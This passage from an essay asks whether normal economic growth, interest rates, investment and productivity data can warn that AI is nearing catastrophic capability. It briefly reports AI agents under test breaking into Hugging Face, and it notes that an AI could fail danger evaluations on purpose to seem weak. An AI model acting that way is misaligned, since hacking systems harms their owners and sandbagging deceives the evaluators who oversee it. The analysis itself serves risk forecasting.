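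Early figures can also be wrong by enough to matter. The German chemical company Wacker's *Annual Report 2021* cites an IMF figure of 5.9% for world growth in 2021, which was strong but well short of the record. By October 2025, the IMF had raised it to 6.6%, equal to the record. Forecasts made during the year are even less reliable. In June 2021, the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* raised its PPP-weighted forecast for 2021 growth by 1.4 percentage points from January.

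It would therefore be a mistake to treat a first estimate of 7.1% very differently from one of 6.9%. But a first estimate of 10% would still be far above the record after a revision as large as the one for 2021.

### Recoveries, catch-up growth and other false alarms

The 2021 figure was a rebound from the pandemic, as measuring from the previous peak shows. According to the IMF, world output fell by 2.7% in 2020 and rose by 6.6% in 2021, which left it 3.7% above its 2019 level. That is growth of only 1.8% a year. For the advanced economies alone, the IMF reports a fall of 3.9% and then a rise of 6.1%, or growth of about 1% a year over the two years.

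The 2021 rebound in world output could easily have set a growth record without any contribution from AI. If output had returned that year to the level implied by steady 3% growth from 2019, it would have grown 9%. A forecaster should therefore compare output with its previous peak, as Erdil and Besiroglu do.

A rebound is much less likely to produce a whole four-year doubling. One participant in the 2020 poll suspected that world output would next double after a severe war or depression. Suppose output recovered within four years to the level it would have reached by growing 3% a year from its old peak. That recovery would count as a doubling only if output had first fallen by about 44%. World output fell by less than 3% in 2020. A 44% fall would be obvious to everyone, but a carelessly worded bet might still pay out on the recovery.

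Catch-up growth happens when poorer countries adopt technology and build equipment that richer countries already have. It can raise world growth for decades without any new frontier technology, but it probably couldn't produce 7% world growth on its own today. Advanced economies make up roughly 40% of world output at PPP. If they keep growing at 1.8%, all the other countries together would have to grow by about 10.5% a year, roughly as fast as China during its boom.

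Growth in the advanced economies is the best check, because these countries have little catching up to do. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) also has figures for individual emerging economies, which would show whether a few fast-growing countries explained a rise in the world total. Looking at the groups separately can also reveal an AI boom sooner. If AI raised growth in the advanced economies from 1.8% to 10% and had no effect elsewhere, world growth at PPP would be about 6.4%, still below the record, and a forecaster who watched only the world total would miss the change.

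A construction boom could be harder to interpret. New data centers raise output even if the AI they run never does much useful work. Adding four percentage points to world growth through construction alone would take about $5 trillion more investment than the year before. Spending on that scale would show that investors expected enormous profits, but they could be wrong. Growth would then fall back when they stopped building. If AI were already replacing human work, output of ordinary goods and services should also be rising quickly.

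A single record year should change a forecaster's mind considerably. None of the 64 annual growth rates of world output from 1961 to 2024 reached 7%. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives a 1-in-66 chance that ordinary causes produce a year of 7% growth. Suppose the forecaster had given AI a 5% chance of pushing growth above 7% that year. If growth did exceed 7%, they should think it about 78% likely that AI was responsible, and more once they had ruled out a rebound and catch-up growth.

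A second record year would be much stronger evidence, but if AI output is tripling annually, waiting for it would use up one of the two years left when the first figure comes out.

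## What the absence of a fast doubling tells a forecaster

World output is growing by about 3% a year, much as it did before ChatGPT. If AI can gain a catastrophic capability before it speeds up growth, as Kokotajlo argues, then normal growth only counts against the futures in which the economy changes first. Some people are reassured by normal growth and conclude that dangerous AI can't be near, because they expect AI able to threaten the world to transform the economy first.

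### How much should normal growth lower the estimate?

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that catastrophic capability arrives within three years without growth accelerating first, a 15% chance that it arrives within three years, but after growth has visibly accelerated, and a 70% chance that it arrives later. The forecaster then learns that growth today is normal.

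Normal growth is just what one would expect if no acceleration comes first, or if the capability is still far off. If an acceleration has to come first and only three years remain, growth should probably have picked up already, so the forecaster gives normal growth a probability of only 0.1 in that case. Multiplying each prior by the probability of normal growth, and dividing by the total of 86.5%, gives the updated estimates:

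| Catastrophic capability arrives | Prior | Probability of normal growth today | Product | Updated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within three years, without warning from growth | 15% | 1 | 15% | 17.3% |
| Within three years, after visible acceleration | 15% | 0.1 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Later | 70% | 1 | 70% | 80.9% |

The chance that the capability arrives within three years falls from 30% to 19%, but cases where it arrives without warning now make up 91% of that chance, up from 50%. The forecaster should therefore worry somewhat less about the next three years, but should also expect output figures to give almost no warning if the capability does arrive by then.

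Even if normal growth ruled out the future with a visible acceleration, the chance would fall only to 18%, because the growth figures are not evidence against the no-warning future. The next table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chance within three years, after seeing normal growth | Share of that chance without warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 19% | 91% |
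| Normal growth has probability 1/3, not 0.1, if an acceleration comes first | 22% | 75% |
| Prior of 25% without warning and 5% with | 27% | 98% |
| Prior of 5% without warning and 25% with | 10% | 67% |
| Prior of 0% without warning and 30% with | 4% | 0% |

The figure of 0.1 is probably too low. Suppose growth visibly accelerates two years before the capability arrives, and the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next three years. The acceleration should then already be visible in two-thirds of cases, so the probability of seeing normal growth today is 1/3. Over a ten-year period, that probability rises to 0.8, so normal growth today is very weak evidence about whether the capability will arrive in that time.

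Normal growth is really reassuring only in the last row, for someone who is sure that the economy will change before any catastrophe. Christiano is fairly close to this view, since he expects growth to speed up first. Yudkowsky would put most of his probability on the no-warning future, so normal growth should hardly change his mind.

Each further report of normal growth also gives a forecaster less reassurance. If a second set of normal figures came out soon after the first and counted as fresh evidence of the same strength, the chance in the original example would fall only from 19% to 18%, because the forecaster would already give little probability to the future that normal growth counts against.

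### Growth and AI ability in late 2026

The United States is the best test case, because many of the leading AI companies are American and US agencies publish quickly. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it would double in about 16 years. But quarterly growth varies a lot, and it was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes much of the revision to new data on software prices and says another estimate is due on December 23.

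Some of this growth comes from building AI rather than using it. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, according to the first estimate. The net effect on output was smaller than this rate suggests, because many of the chips were imported and data centers displaced home building.

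If AI were taking over people's work, output per hour should be rising faster. In the third quarter it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Quartz (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 2.1%, so recent growth is fast only in comparison with the unusually slow years from 2007 to 2019.

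AI's abilities in late 2026 are remarkable. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by the independent evaluator METR.

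AI can become much more capable without raising output much. The Riemann proof is an extreme example, because nobody sells a theorem. It adds to GDP only through what Anthropic spent finding it, and a hundred more like it would hardly change US growth. Software is a fairer test, since businesses pay a lot for it, but in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model even unlimited free software would raise output by only about 1%. Normal growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with AI that programs extremely well.

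None of this shows that AI has a catastrophic capability, or is close to one. A computer can check each step of a proof, so an AI working on one can find out at once whether an idea works. A plan to seize power or spread a disease would involve people, equipment and unexpected events, and the AI couldn't test most of it in advance. Breaking into one company's systems is also far from causing a global disaster. But the events of late 2026 do undermine the assumption that an AI with such remarkable abilities would already have visibly raised growth. In the example, that is a reason to move some probability from the future with a visible acceleration to the one without.

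### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker is a more systematic way to look for early signs in economic data. It grew out of a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed six signs that AI was about to cause explosive growth and concluded that such growth was "not near". The lab kept three of these signs and added nine. It left out productivity growth that the official accounts miss, because regular data was lacking, but plans to add it.

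These were the lab's verdicts on July 1, 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity, of labor productivity and of energy use; capital's share of the supply chain in electronics, and in the industry where it is highest |
| Mild | The ten-year real interest rate; growth of electricity generation; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets |
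| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |

The two supply-chain indicators are probably the most informative about explosive growth. They estimate the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to the owners of capital, counting every supplier. A share of 100% would mean that machines make the product, its parts and the machines themselves without any human labor. In electronics, this share is flat or slightly falling.

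To reach its verdicts, the lab first fits a straight-line trend to each indicator's history, typically from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of one high year to follow another. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019, assuming that the trend stopped in 2010 and the indicator has only fluctuated around its 2010 level since, and compares the latest one-year average with the simulated ones. An average in the top 5% counts as strong evidence of a transformation, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20% as evidence against it.

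An indicator can therefore score "strong" just by continuing a trend that began before modern AI. The lab chose this deliberately because it treats a trend's persistence as evidence. But both strong indicators earned their scores this way, so they provide little evidence about whether anything has changed since ChatGPT.

Some high scores would also occur by chance. If all twelve indicators had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, we would expect two or three to be above the 80th percentile. Six are above it, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the indicators were independent. But several of them overlap, and the two long trends account for part of the excess. The lab's conclusion that there is no decisive evidence seems right.

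Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note last updated on August 10, lists seven indicators as neutral, three as mild and two as strong as of May. By July, only the real interest rate had changed, from neutral to mild.

The tracker is better suited to confirming a transformation than to predicting one. The lab says it prefers direct measures of economic impact to "more leading, speculative indicators", and averaging over a year delays the signal further. All twelve indicators are for the United States, so the tracker could miss a boom elsewhere.

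### Would interest rates rise first?

Interest rates are the exception among the twelve, because they depend on what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, or if they expect AI to kill them. In either case, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

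In the simplest textbook model, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + m + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, expecting 30% growth instead of 2% raises the interest rate by 28 percentage points.

Rates should rise far less if investors only consider such a future possible. Suppose they see a 10% chance that within 30 years AI makes money worthless, either because everyone is dead or because everything is free. A 30-year bond loses 10% of its value, which raises its yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. If they saw a 30% chance of this within ten years, the ten-year yield would rise by about 3.6 points. Stable rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect extinction or unlimited plenty soon, but poor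 evidence about smaller or more distant risks. They are even weaker evidence about a catastrophic capability that leads to neither outcome.

Chow and colleagues found some support for the link in historical data. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They warn that these observations overlap and show only a correlation, but they also found the link in data from surveys of professional forecasters.

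In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low in early 2023. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Some people accepted only the first possibility. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses interest rates and asset prices to argue that investors consider such AI unlikely by 2043.

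Rates have risen a lot since then. In August 2026, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real yields in the major economies were at their highest in more than a decade and that 30-year US yields were near an 18-year high. Anyone who took low rates in 2023 as evidence against transformative AI should, to be consistent, take this rise as evidence for it. But it is weak evidence, because yields were about as high around 2008, and Robertson links the rise to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies, which would push up yields even if nobody expected explosive growth.

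How bond prices react to new AI models is even harder to reconcile with the simple theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds before and after 30 release dates of major models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around models whose release led Metaculus forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Under the theory, good news about AI progress should have raised yields.

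In the simplest model, the fall after a typical release means that investors expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or that they see a lower chance of extinction or unlimited plenty. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which investors expect faster growth. For example, AI profits might go mostly to rich households that save a lot, or might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

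A model by the economist Caleb Maresca gives forecasters another reason not to treat steady interest rates as a sign that no acceleration is coming. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most human labor could raise growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate fell to near zero. In the model, shares become so risky that investors demand a return over 20 percentage points higher than on safe bonds. Real interest rates could therefore rise, fall or stay the same before an acceleration. A rise of several percentage points in many countries, with no matching increase in borrowing, would still be a sign of acceleration worth taking seriously.

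### Share prices, investment and revenue

Share prices are at least as ambiguous. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. If investors feared extinction, prices would fall. A forecaster who sees the market rise can't tell whether investors have become more optimistic about AI's abilities or less worried about its dangers.

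*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates the growth that would justify current share prices. It uses a standard formula in which the dividend yield equals the return investors require minus the growth rate of dividends. In May 2026, the yield on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was 1.06%. If investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year in the long run, far faster than the economy has ever grown over a long period. But the 8% includes an assumed 5-point reward for the risk of holding shares. With a 3-point reward, the implied growth is under 5%. The dividend yield also leaves out the money companies return to shareholders by buying back their own shares.

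Investment has already moved. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023. It rose to $381 billion in 2025, and the companies' forecasts and analysts' estimates imply about $755 billion for 2026. That is roughly 2.4% of US GDP, well above the 1.5% that the telecommunications boom reached in the late 1990s. (The comparison is approximate, since the companies also build abroad.)

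Wachter and Wachter work backward from this spending to calculate that the companies will lose money unless AI has become, or soon becomes, about 2.7 times as productive as before the boom. They then add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. By 2030, the extra growth in GDP ranges from 5 percentage points if neither jump happens to 58 points if both do.

Even the "singularity" case, which includes both jumps, doesn't produce a four-year doubling by then. With ordinary growth added, US output would be about 70% higher. A forecaster could therefore believe that the AI companies are investing sensibly and still expect no fast doubling this decade.

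Investment reflects what managers believe, which may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fiber-optic cables that companies laid in the late 1990s for customers who didn't come. They also note that in a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company may invest as if it will win, so together they build too much. Danger also doesn't necessarily rise with investment, since a company might find a catastrophic capability through a better algorithm without building anything.

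Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful now, because customers have to pay for it. Second Thoughts' *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 to $47 billion by mid-2026, which was only 0.037% of the world economy. If it kept growing at that rate, it would equal world output by the end of 2029, though the essay offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. An observer following revenue would have noticed rapid growth years before anyone following GDP. But revenue doesn't include the work that AI does for its own developers, and a company could choose not to sell its most dangerous model.

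### Direct tests of AI's abilities

A forecaster worried about catastrophic capability can also look at direct tests of it. Before an AI goes on sale, evaluators can give it difficult tasks in hacking, biology or AI research and see whether it succeeds. By contrast, output figures for a given year come out months after the year ends and reflect AI that businesses have had time to adopt.

AI test results have improved much faster than the economy has grown. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US Federal Reserve staff, cites METR's finding that new models can complete longer and longer software tasks. It also cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. The paper adds that it is hard to translate measured abilities into real productivity.

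The same difficulty applies to testing for danger. An AI that passes a set of hacking tests may still be unable to disable a power grid, because real defenders respond and real systems are messier. Tests can also miss a danger if the evaluator doesn't think of the right task, doesn't give the AI good enough tools, or can't get access to a company's strongest internal model. An AI could also fail on purpose if it expects to gain from appearing weak.

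Direct tests have these serious gaps, but they at least measure the abilities a forecaster is worried about. If output growth stayed at 3% while AI began to pass realistic tests of abilities that could cause a catastrophe, the forecast should rest mainly on the tests. If the AI failed them, that would be more reassuring than normal growth, provided the evaluators had full access to the AI and had tried hard to get it to succeed.

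### Slow diffusion or limited usefulness?

Many economists instead think the statistics show little effect from AI because useful technology takes a long time to spread, as earlier inventions did. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the AI boom won't appear in productivity data until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things with it.

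Carollo and colleagues find that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all, although adoption is growing rapidly. They conclude that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. But they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labor market is still to come.

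Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks the delay is already ending. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that he expects productivity to follow a J-curve. Companies first spend heavily on reorganizing and training, which lowers measured productivity, and the benefits arrive later. He estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and took this as a sign that the "harvest phase" was starting.

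The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that the data are noisy and that the growth could come from building data centers. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. He had said that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend, and later figures haven't strengthened his case. Year-over-year productivity growth was 2.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.1% in the third, and in July his own lab rated both of its productivity indicators neutral.

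A more skeptical explanation is that AI isn't very useful for most work. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, allows for this. Ma quotes him as saying that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" and that there may or may not be a J-curve. Some recent surveys show workplace use of AI falling, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's research note.

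These explanations have very different implications for AI's ability to cause a catastrophe. If there has been no fast doubling because hospitals, banks and governments are slow to adopt AI, the output figures are almost no guide to what the best systems can do. A small group that wanted to misuse AI, or an AI acting on its own, wouldn't have to wait for those institutions to change their procedures. But if AI is of limited use because it is unreliable or can't carry out long projects in the real world, those weaknesses would also make it less dangerous.

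AI close to a catastrophic capability would presumably be useful for many other things, so normal growth would be somewhat less likely in the no-warning future from the example at the start. If the forecaster lowers the probability of normal growth in that future from 1 to 0.7, the chance of catastrophic capability within three years falls from 19% to 15%. The skeptics' reading therefore deserves some weight, but the risk is not negligible.

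Evidence from industries that already use AI heavily can help separate the two explanations. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, whom Ma also quotes, pointed out that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. He concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity there. Firms that overhired during the pandemic might have cut jobs anyway, but Brown thinks the cuts have gone on too long for that to be the whole explanation.

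Using payroll data from 25,000 US firms, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that since ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2% a year in the least exposed. The decline is steepest where people hand whole tasks over to AI. Other researchers disagree about the cause. One study found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Young workers are about 7% of the employees in the Stanford sample, so even a large effect on them barely changes the national figures.

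Together with the programming at AI companies, this evidence favors slow diffusion over limited usefulness, at least for work on computers. It is much weaker evidence about physical work. If software firms used AI for most of their programming for several more years and their productivity still grew at an ordinary rate, limited usefulness would become the better explanation.
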